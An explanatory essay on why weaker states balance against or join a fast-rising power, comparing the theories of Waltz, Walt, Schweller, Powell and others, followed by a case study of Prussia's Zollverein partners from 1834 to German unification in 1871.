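# When weaker states join a rapidly rising leader instead of opposing it

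## The choices open to weaker states and the theories that predict them

When one state grows much faster than the states around it, the other governments have to decide which states to side with, which to side against, and whether to take a side at all. Scholars of international relations call this choice alignment. German princes faced it as Napoleon's armies moved east, and Arab governments faced it in the 1950s, when Egypt tried to lead the region. Governments that depend on American chips, cloud computing and AI models face a version of it now.

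Suppose a small country's largest neighbour pulls further ahead of it and other nearby countries every year, in wealth and in weapons. The small country could propose that those falling behind combine their strength while they still have enough for it to matter. It could instead offer the neighbour its support in return for territory, money or protection. Or it could keep quiet and hope that the neighbour threatens someone else.

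How far a rising leader can go depends on whether most weaker states join it or oppose it. Rapid growth is partly self-defeating if each gain provokes more resistance, but the leader's advantage keeps growing if each gain brings in new followers. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) compares joining to a ball rolling down a slope, where early success produces more success. Opposition instead pushes the system back towards where it started.

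### Five responses

Scholars draw the lines between the possible responses in different places, but five terms cover most of what states do.

- Balancing means opposing a strong or threatening state, by allying with others against it or by building up one's own strength. Prussia and Austria did this in 1813, when they joined Britain and Russia against Napoleon.
- Bandwagoning means aligning with the strong or threatening state, out of fear or for gain. Bavaria did it for gain in 1805, when it supported Napoleon with 20,000 troops in return for a pledge to increase its power.
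- Accommodation means giving way to a stronger state's main demands without formally joining its side. In 1946 Iran's prime minister, Qavam, agreed to an oil deal with the Soviet Union and invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into the cabinet, but Iran did not become a Soviet ally.
- Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers at once so as not to depend on either. A Southeast Asian government hedges if it trades heavily with China and keeps up its military ties with the United States.
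- Hiding means recognising a threat and deliberately doing nothing about it. Turkey tried to stay out of the Second World War and declared war on Germany only in February 1945, under Allied pressure.

A counter-coalition is a group of states that pool resources to limit the leader's power over them. Buck-passing is staying out of that effort in the hope that another state will bear the burden.

In practice the categories overlap. Walt (1988), in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, advised states to align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other, which is close to hedging. Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, Balance, and Stability*, saw this as a retreat from Walt's original sharp choice between balancing and bandwagoning. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, instead use both terms only for military behaviour. By their definition, a country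 that rebuilds its whole economy around the leader but sends no soldiers has not bandwagoned. By the wider definition above, it has, provided it also takes the leader's side when it matters.

### Waltz: states join the weaker side

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set the terms of the modern debate, expected states to oppose the strongest among them. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to put its own survival first and treat power only as a means to it. A state that joins the stronger of two coalitions may well win, but it then has to live with a partner strong enough to dominate it. On the weaker side, its help counts for more and its partners can do it less harm. Waltz therefore argued that secondary states, if they are free to choose, "flock to the weaker side," a line that Walt quotes.

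Timing is another reason to oppose a rising leader. Walt (1985) points out in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that a state that fails to curb a would-be dominant power early may be unable to do so later. Joining that power instead means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", but nothing obliges a benevolent leader to stay that way once it has no rivals left.

Waltz made this argument on the condition that the weaker coalition, once formed, would be strong enough to deter the other side from attacking. If a leader grows too powerful for any coalition to do that, as some scholars later argued the United States had after 1991, Waltz's reason for joining the weaker side no longer applies.

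### Walt: states oppose the most threatening state

The great coalitions of the twentieth century are hard to explain by power alone. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia held 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria, yet the United States joined the larger side. After the United States entered the war and Russia left it, the coalition's share rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe allied with the United States. If Western European states had simply opposed the strongest state, they would have allied with the Soviet Union.

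Walt, a former student of Waltz's, used these figures to argue that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful one. Germany was weaker than its enemies put together, but it frightened them more. Threat in this theory has four components:

- total power, meaning all the resources a state can draw on
- nearness, since a neighbour can do more harm than a distant state of the same size
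- offensive capability, meaning forces suited to attacking others
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other governments believe the state to be

The Soviet Union looked threatening to Europeans on most of these counts. It was large and close, its army trained for offensive war, and its official ideology called for world revolution. The United States was more powerful, but an ocean separated it from Europe.

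The fourth component, perceived intentions, adds a lot to the theory but is also the part most open to criticism. Researchers can look up total power and distance, but they usually have to infer perceived intentions from what governments said and did, including the alliances that the theory is meant to explain. If a state joins a strong neighbour, a defender of the theory can always say that the neighbour must not have seemed very threatening. Walt fairly replies that a balance of power is difficult to measure too, but a good test of the theory still needs evidence about perceptions from before the alignment.

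Walt did not expect every state to balance. Slantchev (2001), reviewing Walt's 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*, lists the circumstances in which joining the threatening state becomes more likely. A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition but can still draw the leader's anger by opposing it. A state with no available allies has nobody to balance with. (States that are too confident in their allies, by contrast, leave the work of balancing to one another.) A state may also join because it hopes that friendliness will moderate the leader's aims. Once the outcome of a war looks settled, states that had been opposing the leader or waiting tend to move to the winning side.

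A small country facing a leader that is racing ahead may meet three of these exceptions at once: it is weak, its possible allies are weakening too, and the contest looks more settled each year. For such a country, balance-of-threat theory, which is known for predicting that states balance, predicts something much closer to joining the leader, unless the leader behaves so badly that nobody believes it can be appeased.

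Iran in 1946 is a useful test of how far the exceptions reach because it was so exposed. Soviet troops had occupied its north, and a Soviet-backed republic held the province of Azerbaijan. Iranian officials repeatedly asked what help the United States would give, but the answers were vague, and the American ambassador mostly advised them to rely on the United Nations. Qavam tried conciliation, but by September it had produced nothing, and he began to consider a sharp change of policy. In October the Shah ordered the Tudeh ministers out of the cabinet. Washington announced a sale of military equipment only after that, on 28 October. Walt presents this as balancing without a guarantee. Some historians give more credit to the American ambassador's private encouragement, so Iranian leaders may have felt less alone than the official record suggests. Even so, Iran turned to opposition with little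 assurance of help, after accommodation had failed to satisfy the Soviet Union.

Walt (1987) draws his main evidence in *The Origins of Alliances* from a survey of alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979. He concludes that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, that shared ideology mattered less than threats, and that neither foreign aid nor political penetration was a powerful cause of alignment by itself. Egypt under President Gamal Abdel Nasser is an example. According to Slantchev's summary, by the end of 1956 Nasser had brought Syria, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Yemen into line with Egypt, partly by playing on fear of Western influence and partly by using Arab nationalism to intimidate Jordan. Egypt had protected other Arab states against Iraq and its Western partners, but now Egypt itself looked dangerous because it was the strongest state in the region and wanted to run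 it. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke away and aligned with Iraq. Arab governments managed an effective joint effort against Israel only in 1973, after Nasser had died and Egypt had given up trying to dominate them.

This leader attracted followers and then lost them by rising, but the lesson for other leaders is limited because both superpowers were competing for clients in the region. A government that fell out with one patron could usually turn to the other. Snyder notes that this setting gave the region's alliances distinctive features, including a preference for superpower support over alignment with neighbours. States there therefore rarely had "no available allies", the condition under which Walt expects states to give in.

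The finding on foreign aid has the same limit. Aid gave patrons little control over recipients in the Middle East because recipients had alternatives and cared more about the issues at stake than their patrons did. Slantchev's summary also lists Walt's conditions for aid to work as leverage: the supplier has a monopoly on something important, needs the recipient less than the recipient needs it, cares more about the outcome, and is free to increase or reduce the supply. In 1945, Albert Hirschman had made a related argument about trade. Walt's conditions did not hold for arms and grain during the Cold War. Where they do hold, his evidence gives no reason to expect aid to be ineffective.

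### Schweller: states also join for gain

Randall Schweller accepts most of Walt's findings about threatened states but disagrees with Walt's choice of which states to study. Walt defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger, and studied only countries that faced a significant external threat. Schweller objects that this leaves out states that join a leader because it offers them something they want, which they may do without being threatened.

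The disagreement about cases rests on a disagreement about what states want. Waltz and Walt hold that a state aims above all to keep what it has. Schweller replies that this is true only of satisfied states. Others want territory, status or a different international order, and the stronger side attracts them because it can deliver these things. In 1936 Mussolini wanted to dominate the Mediterranean. Hitler supported that aim and Britain and France did not, so it made no sense to tell Mussolini that Italy would be more appreciated on the weaker side. Italy later suffered heavily for its choice, but Schweller points out that this was because the entry of the United States made its side the weaker one.

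A state may also join the stronger side for security without trying to appease the most dangerous state. When two coalitions are about to fight, a small state between them that finds both equally dangerous may join the stronger one because losing is worse than winning. In the War of the Spanish Succession, Italians who had little liking for either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs sided with Austria after its forces beat the French at Chiari.

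Schweller sorts bandwagoning into four kinds.

In jackal bandwagoning, a smaller dissatisfied state follows a larger one to share in its gains. Usually the two agree on spheres of influence, and the smaller state backs the leader's expansion in return. The leader may not need the help and may just want to keep the smaller state out of a counter-coalition, which it can do at little sacrifice by sharing the spoils. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought off nearly every power that had previously opposed him. Charles II of England received an annual subsidy of £225,000 and the promise of land around the Scheldt estuary. Hungary got part of Slovakia in 1938 and all of Ruthenia by March 1939, and then aligned its foreign policy with Germany's.

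Piling on happens when a war is nearly over. Some states want a share of the victory without having fought for it, which is how Schweller interpreted the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan in 1945. Others fear punishment if they stay out. The Allies had announced that only countries at war with the Axis by 1 March 1945 could attend the conference that set up the United Nations, and Turkey declared war about a week before that deadline.

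In wave-of-the-future bandwagoning, states join a rising power because they believe it represents the future. During the Cold War, many poorer countries were drawn to communism because they thought they could profit by it, as they believed the Soviets and the Chinese had. Schweller judges that Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever did. Japan moved towards Germany after the German victories of May 1940, when the catchphrase in Tokyo was "Don't miss the bus". Its motives were mixed, since it also wanted the French and Dutch colonies in Asia, which those victories had left poorly defended.

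Contagion, or the domino effect, starts with an outside event and spreads through countries with close links to one another. American officials feared for decades that communism would spread this way. The effect need not be harmful. For example, after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed their accord in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly sought similar arrangements.

Of the four, wave-of-the-future bandwagoning depends least on war. It needs only a widespread belief that one country has found what works and that latecomers will do badly, not conquered land to hand out or an army at the border.

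Schweller then tries to predict which states will join, using a theory called the balance of interests. Let *x* be how much a state will sacrifice to gain things it does not have, and *y* how much it will sacrifice to defend what it has. Its interest is the difference *x* − *y*. A state with a strongly negative value is satisfied, and it balances or passes the buck. A state with a strongly positive value has unlimited aims, as Nazi Germany did, and it neither balances nor joins because others join it. Two types fall in between. "Lambs" will sacrifice little for either purpose. They appease, follow trends or keep their distance. "Jackals" will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have and somewhat more to extend it, so they are greedy but careful, and join a leader when that looks safe.

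A lamb with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 scores 0 and a jackal with *x* = 9 and *y* = 8 scores 1, so they sit side by side on Schweller's line even though they behave quite differently. The theory therefore needs both numbers. It also needs a way to measure them before the state acts, or it has the same problem as Walt's "perceived intentions". Schweller also argues that order in the whole system lasts as long as the satisfied states are together much stronger than the dissatisfied ones. This implies that a leader most states are content with could be very strong and provoke nobody, which Waltz's theory does not predict.

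Schweller's article covers five centuries and leaves little doubt that joining for gain is common. It cannot show that joining is more common than balancing, because Schweller picks striking cases and does not go through all the states that had the choice. The article's most useful evidence may be about how joining ends. Napoleon gained one ally after another by offering land, and Russia accepted an alliance right after losing to him at Friedland in 1807. When Prussia's foreign minister proposed that Prussia join as well, Napoleon refused, took a third of its territory and left garrisons behind. Spain and Austria also tried to get along with him. Schweller concludes that the coalition that beat Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. Hitler repeated the mistake by attacking the Soviet Union. On this account, the leading state's power alone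 was not enough to bring the coalition together.

### Rulers, historians and the 1930s

Other critics thought that Walt had misidentified who was making the choice. The political scientist Deborah Larson started from rulers, who want first to stay in office. If a regime is insecure at home, siding with a strong power can end that power's support for subversion, weaken domestic rivals, bring in money, and lend the ruler some of the great power's prestige. Larson used these differences in domestic position to explain why countries in similar positions abroad make opposite choices.

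Steven David made a related argument about the poorer countries of the Cold War and called it omnibalancing. Rulers there faced threats from foreign states and from coups, insurgents and rival factions at home, and the domestic threats were often deadlier. A ruler might therefore align with a hostile superpower to get it to stop backing the rebels. David's cases include Egypt's move from the Soviet Union to the United States in the 1970s and Ethiopia's move in the opposite direction.

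Walt's defenders had two replies, which Schweller reports and largely accepts. The first is that countries with illegitimate rulers and feeble institutions are weak, and Walt already expected weak countries to bandwagon. The second, which is close to David's own view, is that a ruler who appeases a foreign enemy to deal with a worse one at home is still balancing against the greatest danger. But once "threat" includes a ruler's domestic opponents, nearly any alignment counts as balancing against somebody, and the claim that balancing predominates no longer helps predict which way a country will turn. Larson and David offer a better way to predict this, which is to look at what the ruler fears most and whether the rising leader can do anything about it.

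Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, objected that the theorists had the record wrong. He argued that states facing a dominant power often hid from the problem or joined the stronger side, and turned to balancing late, when other methods had failed. He had also argued earlier that alliances do more than oppose threats. In Walt's summary, some are pacts of restraint, which accommodate a threatening state by tying it into an agreement, and others are tools that great powers use to manage weaker ones. So a treaty between a weak state and a strong one does not by itself show which one hoped to control the other.

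Schweller gives four sensible reasons for hiding, though it looks foolish in hindsight when it fails. The aggressor may exhaust itself or decide that it has enough. Its growth may alarm other large states, which then step in. Its coalition may break up over the spoils. Or its own public may tire of the sacrifices and replace the government. In each case, the hiding state benefits if it can arrange to be attacked last.

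Much of the argument over Walt centered on Europe in the 1930s. Robert Kaufman called it an easy test for balance-of-threat theory. Germany was powerful, close, rearming and led by a man who had announced his aims, yet the Western democracies appeased it for years. Kaufman blamed democratic politics, which delays and weakens balancing. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions had been ambiguous until the Munich agreement of September 1938, and that Britain and France responded vigorously after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Schweller found Walt's reply convincing. A year before that reply, Snyder had written that the diplomacy of the 1930s does not support Walt's original claim that balancing predominates, though the decade was hardly typical.

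Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Walt's reply explains why Britain and France balanced when they did, but it explains little about Central and Eastern Europe, where several countries had already moved towards Germany by 1939. A theory that correctly predicts balancing is of little use to smaller states if the balancing can come after they have changed sides.

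Walt allowed that weak states are the most likely to bandwagon. Eric Labs, by contrast, studied small states under threat and concluded that bandwagoning is their last choice. Schweller notes that Labs treated bandwagoning as capitulation and left out bandwagoning for spoils. Even if small states are very reluctant to capitulate, they may still be willing to join a stronger state for gain.

### Powell's model

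Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), modeled the choice as a game between three states. A potential attacker moves first and can attack one of the others, both, or neither. If it attacks only one, the third state can then join the attacker, join the target, or wait. The two sides fight, and the winners take over what the losers had. Finally, the survivors bargain over who gets what. Each one's share depends on how it would do if the bargaining failed and they fought again, the possibility the "shadow" in the title refers to.

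The attacker can gain the target's resources but risks losing its own. The target can hope to survive, and to come out larger if it finds a partner and wins. The third state has to consider both the war and the bargaining afterwards. Joining the stronger side improves its chance of winning but weakens its bargaining position with its partner, while joining the weaker side has the opposite effects. Waiting avoids the losses of fighting but leaves it alone with the winner.

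A simple calculation, far cruder than Powell's mathematics, illustrates how these advantages can offset each other. Suppose the attacker has a strength of 50, the target 30 and the third state 20, and everything at stake is worth 100. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and partners divide the winnings in proportion to theirs. If the third state joins the attacker, their side wins 70% of the time and the third state gets 20/70 of the winnings, which averages 20. If it joins the target, their side wins half the time and it gets 20/50, which also averages 20. If it waits, it later faces a winner with a strength of 80 and can again expect 20. The advantages cancel exactly, so any damage from fighting makes waiting the best choice.

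Now suppose that large forces win more often than their size suggests, so that the odds follow the square of each side's strength.

| What the third state does | Odds follow strength | Odds follow the square of strength; partners share by size | Odds follow the square of strength; partners share by who would win a later fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the attacker | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Joins the target | 20 | 20 | 15 |
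| Waits | 20 | 6 | 6 |

Waiting becomes a very bad choice because the winner of the first war is now overwhelmingly strong. Whether a weaker state should join the attacker or oppose it depends on how the attacker will treat its partner afterwards. If the attacker will divide the gains in proportion to size, joining it is the best choice. If it will give its partner only what the partner could force it to give, the weaker state does better to side with the target, even though that side wins only half the time.

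Powell concluded that states have no general tendency to balance. What they do depends on how much they would lose by fighting, how much strength forces gain by combining, and how ready each state is to use force. Savic and Shirkey place Powell's book among the works that treat buck-passing as central to why balancing fails. They also cite it for the point that a state balances only if it expects to lose less by dealing with the threat now than by dealing with it later.

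Savic and Shirkey argue that weaker states and the rising state should both prefer a bargain to balancing, which burdens the states that do it and is unwelcome to the state they oppose. Whenever states do balance, they argue, a commitment problem has prevented the bargain: the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its new strength later. An aggressive state and a harmless one will both say that they mean no harm, and a government that is sincere today may change its mind or lose office. For example, if China could irrevocably give up its claims in the South China Sea, Savic and Shirkey see little reason for Southeast Asian states to forgo the benefits of trade with it and balance against it.

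They also find that states are more likely to put off balancing than to leave it to another state, and that uncertainty about how strong a rising state will become causes more trouble than uncertainty about what it wants. If they are right, very fast growth should make states hesitate, because estimates of the leader's strength go out of date quickly.

In other formal models, the choice also depends on who the partner is and how far ahead the leader is. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, which models allies who distrust each other, finds no uniform preference for bandwagoning or balancing; in general it is better to bandwagon with friends and to balance with enemies. Wang (2025) models states that ally with or against a superpower according to its wealth and strength, and finds a tipping point at which a small economic change upsets the whole pattern of alliances.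 Both results come from models of simplified states, but they suggest that a long stretch without a counter-coalition is weak evidence that one will never form.

### How the definition changes the count

Much of the disagreement about how often states balance comes from scholars counting different things. The largest example is Western Europe's alliance with the United States after 1945, where the classification of a dozen countries depends on how bandwagoning is defined. Waltz defined it as joining the stronger side, which means most of Western Europe bandwagoned. Walt defines it as joining the more threatening side, and by that definition the same countries balanced against the Soviet Union.

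Italy's declaration of war on France in 1940 is harder to classify. It was bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, since Germany was winning. Schweller agrees and adds that the motive was gain. Walt also cites it as bandwagoning to share the spoils of victory. But Walt's survey defined bandwagoning as a response to a threat, and security from Germany was not Italy's main reason, so by that definition the case should not count. Schweller emphasizes this inconsistency.

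At least two readings of the 1939 pact between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fit the facts equally well. Stalin may have been bandwagoning to turn an attack away from the Soviet Union, or he may have been passing the buck to Britain and France. Schweller doubts that anyone could tell these apart, because both serve the same purpose. Whether countries across Eastern Europe were bandwagoning when they dropped communism in 1989 depends on whether the word includes following a trend or means only giving in to a threat.

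"States usually balance" and "states usually bandwagon" can both be true, of different sets of states. The first, Walt's claim, holds up best for countries that feel seriously threatened, have some strength of their own and can find allies, and nobody in this debate disputes it much for them. To settle the wider question, researchers would have to start with every state within reach of a growing leader, including those that did nothing, and record what each one did before asking why. They would also have to distinguish states that joined from fear from those that joined for gain, because the two motives call for different policies from the leader. A state that joined for gain will leave if the rewards stop, while one that joined from fear, as Schweller warns, tends to leave at the first opportunity.

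For a weak state facing a fast-growing leader, the theories predict the following.

| Theory | What the weak state does | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Joins the weaker side | No coalition could be strong enough to deter the leader |
| Walt | Opposes a threatening leader if it has allies; otherwise tends to give in or join | The leader seems impossible to appease |
| Schweller | Joins for gain if dissatisfied; otherwise appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance | The leader stops rewarding its followers or attacks them |
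| Schroeder | Hides or joins, and balances late | Hiding and joining have both failed |
| Larson and David | Joins if that helps its ruler stay in power | Another power protects the ruler better |
| Powell | Waits, joins or opposes, with no general tendency to balance | The costs of fighting, or the gains from combining forces, shift |
| Savic and Shirkey | Balances only if the leader cannot commit to restraint, and often delays | The leader finds a way to bind itself |

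## Prussia's customs partners, who fought it in 1866 and joined it by 1871

Prussia's neighbours are a useful first test of these theories because some of the same governments went to war against Prussia and then joined it within five years. For three decades before that, they had shared a customs union with Prussia, the Zollverein. Henry Wheaton, the American envoy in Berlin, predicted in a dispatch of June 1835 that the union was bound to increase Prussia's political power. Nationalist historians later described the union as the economic first stage of the German Empire of 1871, but they had trouble explaining why most of its member states took Austria's side in 1866.

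### What the members gained

After 1815 the German Confederation was a loose grouping of 37 sovereign states and four free cities, with Austria and Prussia as its two great powers. It never agreed on a trade policy, so many states put up their own customs borders. Prussia introduced a single tariff for its territory in 1818 and, from 1828, drew other states into its system by treaty. The Zollverein came into force on 1 January 1834. Its members charged the same duties at a common outer border and let most goods move freely inside it.

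Ploeckl (2010), in *The Zollverein and the Formation of a Customs Union*, describes how the members shared customs revenue. The union first repaid members for the cost of running the outer border, then divided the rest by population, regardless of where the goods had entered.

This suited small states, which had long borders to guard for their size. Even Bavaria, the second-largest member, had spent about 25% of its customs revenue on collection in the late 1820s, and the share rose above 40% when it extended its customs border to a detached territory on the Rhine. For the smallest states, a separate customs border could cost as much as it brought in. Princes had another reason to like the arrangement, since their parliaments had little control over this income. Prussia paid for some of these gains. Kreutzmann notes in *Der Deutsche Zollverein von 1834* that Prussia's customs revenue fell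 in the first years while the other members' revenue rose clearly.

In 1828 Saxony, Hanover, Hesse-Cassel and several smaller states formed a counter-coalition, the Middle German Commercial Union, to stop Prussia from settling the trade question on its own terms. It fell apart within a few years, and Ploeckl's model offers a possible explanation. Each time a state joined Prussia, merchants rerouted their goods through the enlarged customs area, and the states still outside lost duties. Suppose a state earns 100 from its own tariffs while its neighbour is independent, but only 70 once the neighbour has joined. Prussia must offer it more than 100 before the neighbour joins, but only a little over 70 afterwards. Prussia therefore did better by negotiating with states one at a time. Hesse-Cassel, which lay between Prussia's eastern and western halves, changed sides in 1831, and Saxony and the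 Thuringian states followed.

### The threat to end the union

On paper Prussia could not give orders to the other members, since every change to the tariff needed unanimous consent. But the treaties ran for fixed terms, at first eight years and later twelve, and any member could refuse to renew them. The others had more to lose from a refusal than Prussia did, because Prussia controlled much of the traffic between the North Sea and the south.

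Early on, Prussian ministers used the threat of leaving the customs union for purposes unrelated to trade. In 1840 the foreign minister, Werther, raised the possibility in order to put pressure on Bavaria, which was tolerating attacks on Prussia in the Catholic press, according to Kreutzmann's *Bürokratische Funktionseliten und politische Integration im Deutschen Zollverein (1834–1871)* (2009).

The members could best counter such threats by turning to Austria, which from 1849 proposed a customs union between its whole empire and the Zollverein. Prussia gave notice in November 1851 that it would end the Zollverein treaties. Bavaria's leading minister, Ludwig von der Pfordten, wanted to bring Austria into the union or, failing that, to leave it for a southern customs league or closer ties with Austria. But at the talks in Berlin in 1852, most of the members' delegates refused to break up the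 union, even against their governments' wishes. They were customs officials who had spent their careers on it, and ministers could not easily replace them because few other people understood the subject. Hesse-Darmstadt replaced its delegate in 1854 with a man whose brother worked in the Austrian foreign ministry, but only briefly.

Prussia got the customs union renewed in 1853, but it first had to sign a trade treaty with Austria that anticipated Austria's entry into the union. The other members had not dared to leave, but having an alternative had helped them win this concession.

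Prussia set out to prevent a customs union with Austria through the trade treaty it signed with France on 2 August 1862 in the name of the whole Zollverein. The treaty cut many duties and entitled France to any concession that members gave to another country, which ruled out special terms for Austria. Austria's manufacturers also needed more protection than the new tariff allowed. Rudolph Delbrück, the official who ran Prussian customs policy, wrote in his memoirs, as quoted on the history site bismarck-chrono, that "we wanted no German-Austrian customs union".

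Bavaria and Württemberg rejected the French treaty, as the unanimity rule allowed. Die Grenzboten, a liberal weekly that favoured Prussia, complained in late 1862 that Württemberg's government had put the union at risk while the public paid no attention. The union's own treaties expired at the end of 1865, and Prussia got round the veto by giving notice that it would sign new ones only with states that accepted the French terms. Saxony, which had a large export industry, agreed in the spring of 1864, and most of the others followed over the summer. Bavaria and Württemberg gave in that autumn.

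Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president since 1862, was willing at this point to offer Austria some tariff concessions, but Delbrück and his colleagues blocked them. Officials who believed in free trade were thus at least as responsible as Bismarck for Austria's exclusion from the customs union.

### Most of the members side with Austria

The war of 1866 grew out of a quarrel between Austria and Prussia over which of them would lead Germany and over Schleswig and Holstein, which they had taken from Denmark two years earlier. On 10 June Bismarck proposed a new confederation without Austria, and on 14 June the assembly of the existing one voted to mobilise against Prussia. Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden, Saxony, Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Hesse-Darmstadt, Nassau and Frankfurt sided with Austria. All nine belonged to the Zollverein and had renewed its treaties only a year before. Prussia's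 German allies were mostly small northern states such as Oldenburg.

These states feared Prussia for different reasons. Hanover and Hesse-Cassel lay between the two halves of Prussia, so they were the obvious states for it to absorb. Saxony had already lost more than half its territory to Prussia in 1815. Bavaria had influence in Germany because it could manoeuvre between Austria and Prussia, and in a confederation without Austria it would be a distant second to Prussia. In Württemberg, both the government and much of the public expected Prussian leadership to mean Prussian rule. Baden was reluctant to fight Prussia. Its grand duke was the Prussian king's son-in-law and wanted Prussia to lead Germany, but public feeling and the position of his neighbours pushed him into the war on Austria's side.

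Many observers expected Austria to win, so some of these governments may also have thought they were joining the stronger side. This explanation fits Hanover less well. On 15 June Prussia demanded that Hanover, Saxony and Hesse-Cassel stay neutral and accept its plan for Germany. Hanover refused even though Prussian troops were on its border and the main Austrian army was hundreds of kilometres away.

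Customs collection continued during the war. Prussia withdrew its officials from the enemy states, but Kreutzmann finds that the union's institutions otherwise kept working without serious restrictions. Prussia therefore never tested how long its opponents could have held out without their customs revenue, and the war was over in seven weeks. The new treaties ran until the end of 1877, so in June 1866 renewal was more than eleven years away. The members' dependence on the union did not deter them from fighting Prussia, but they may not have expected to lose customs revenue by doing so.

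### From defeat to union

Prussia defeated the Austrians at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866. It then annexed Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, and made Saxony enter a new North German Confederation under Prussian leadership. None of these states chose to join, whereas Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden had a choice, at least formally. In the peace treaty, Austria accepted its exclusion from Germany, and the southern states got the right to form their own league. They never did, partly because Württemberg and Baden did not want Bavaria to lead them.

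Instead, each of the three signed a secret alliance with Prussia in August 1866, Württemberg first and Bavaria last. The partners guaranteed each other's territory, and the southern states agreed to put their armies under the Prussian king's command in a war. France had just asked Prussia for land on the left bank of the Rhine, including the Bavarian Palatinate, and Bismarck made sure the Bavarians knew. He also dropped most of his own demands for Bavarian territory, so Bavaria got both protection from France and leniency from Prussia.

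The peace treaties restored the Zollverein but let either side end it with six months' notice. In 1867 Prussia used this to secure a new treaty, under which a council of governments and an elected customs parliament decided by majority. The southern states lost the veto they had held since 1834, while Prussia kept one over changes to existing rules. In October Bavaria's upper house tried to regain its veto, and many deputies in Württemberg wanted to reject the now-public alliance with Prussia. Bismarck let it be known that no state could keep the customs union without the alliance, and both parliaments gave way by the end of the month.

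Bismarck hoped that the customs parliament would draw the south into a closer political union. But in its first elections, in early 1868, opponents of Prussian leadership won all 17 seats in Württemberg and more than half of Bavaria's 48, though only a minority in Baden. Together with Bismarck's northern opponents, they could block any attempt to widen the parliament's powers. Most of the winners in Württemberg had promised to honor the treaties but fight every step beyond them, so their voters wanted the common market without political union under Prussia. Theodor Schwedes, a former customs official from Hesse-Cassel, warned the nationalists that the south could be won over but not forced.

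Over the next two years Bavaria and Württemberg moved further away from Prussia. The Patriots, a Catholic and strongly Bavarian party, won a majority in Bavaria in 1869 and soon drove out a minister-president they thought too friendly to Prussia. In Württemberg the opposition campaigned against military service on the Prussian model. Baden was so keen to join the northern confederation that the parliament in Berlin debated its admission in February 1870, but Bismarck did not want Baden without the other southern states.

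France declared war on Prussia on 19 July 1870. A committee of the Bavarian lower house, where the Patriots had a majority, recommended armed neutrality, but the full house rejected that and voted money for the war. All three southern armies fought under Prussian command, as their alliances required. Austria stayed neutral. In November the southern governments signed treaties to enter what became the German Empire.

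Bavaria held out for the best terms. Its reserved rights included:

- its own army, under the Bavarian king's command in peacetime
- its own railways, post and telegraph
- its own taxes on beer and spirits
- its own laws on residence, and its own envoys abroad

Württemberg kept its postal service and its drink taxes, and Baden kept only its drink taxes. Fourteen votes in the council of governments could block a change to the constitution, and Bavaria, Württemberg and Saxony together had exactly 14. By accepting this arrangement, Prussia partly solved the commitment problem that Savic and Shirkey describe, and it gave up little that it needed.

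Bismarck also arranged secret payments from the confiscated fortune of the king of Hanover to King Ludwig II of Bavaria, who was short of money for his castles. Bavaria's lower house approved the treaty in January 1871 by 102 votes to 48, two votes above the required two-thirds majority.

### Which explanation fits the order of events

Historians usually attribute the southern states' change of side to some mix of fear of France, the gains of customs membership, and the loss of Austria as a protector. All three were present to some degree in 1870, so the useful evidence is how they changed.

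| When | Could Austria protect the south? | Danger from France | Customs treaties | What the southern states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | Yes, though it offered little on trade | Slight | About to expire | Accepted the French trade treaty |
| June 1866 | Yes | Slight | Fixed until 1877 | Fought Prussia |
| August 1866 | No | High | Open to six months' notice | Signed secret alliances with Prussia |
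| October 1867 | No | Moderate | Open to six months' notice | Upheld the alliances |
| Early 1868 | Not soon | Moderate | Fixed until 1877 | Elected opponents of Prussia, except in Baden |
| July 1870 | No | War | Fixed until 1877 | Fought beside Prussia |
| November 1870 | No | Slight, after French defeats | Fixed until 1877 | Agreed to join the empire |

The gains from membership in the customs union cannot alone explain why the members changed sides, because they were about as large in 1866 as in 1870. They do help explain why the members gave in whenever the union itself was at stake, in 1853, 1864 and 1867. Kreutzmann points out that no state ever left. When the treaties were safe for years, as in June 1866 and early 1868, governments and voters felt free to oppose Prussia. Prussia's leverage was roughly the kind Hirschman later described in trade between unequal partners, but Prussia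 could use it only when a treaty was up for renewal or could be terminated by notice.

Fear of France explains why the southern states fought beside Prussia better than it explains why they gave up their independence. It accounts well for the alliances of August 1866 and the decision to join Prussia's war in July 1870. It explains the elections of 1868 less well, since they came less than a year after France and Prussia had nearly gone to war over Luxembourg. It also doesn't easily explain why the southern states agreed to unification in November 1870, when the Germans had already captured Napoleon III and were besieging Paris. France might have sought revenge later, but the existing alliances already covered that risk.

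The loss of Austria as an ally fits the southern states' sharpest change of course. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden fought Prussia in June 1866, and all three had signed alliances with it within two months of Königgrätz. They stayed out of a union for another four years, which still fits this explanation because it was not yet clear that Austria was finished in Germany. Its new foreign minister, Friedrich von Beust, had led Saxony's government against Prussia in 1866 and spent part of 1868 and 1869 discussing an alliance with France. Austria's neutrality in July 1870 and the French defeats that followed ended any realistic hope that it would recover its position. By late November the other southern governments had agreed to join or were about to, and Bavaria would have had to face the next customs renewal alone if it stayed out.

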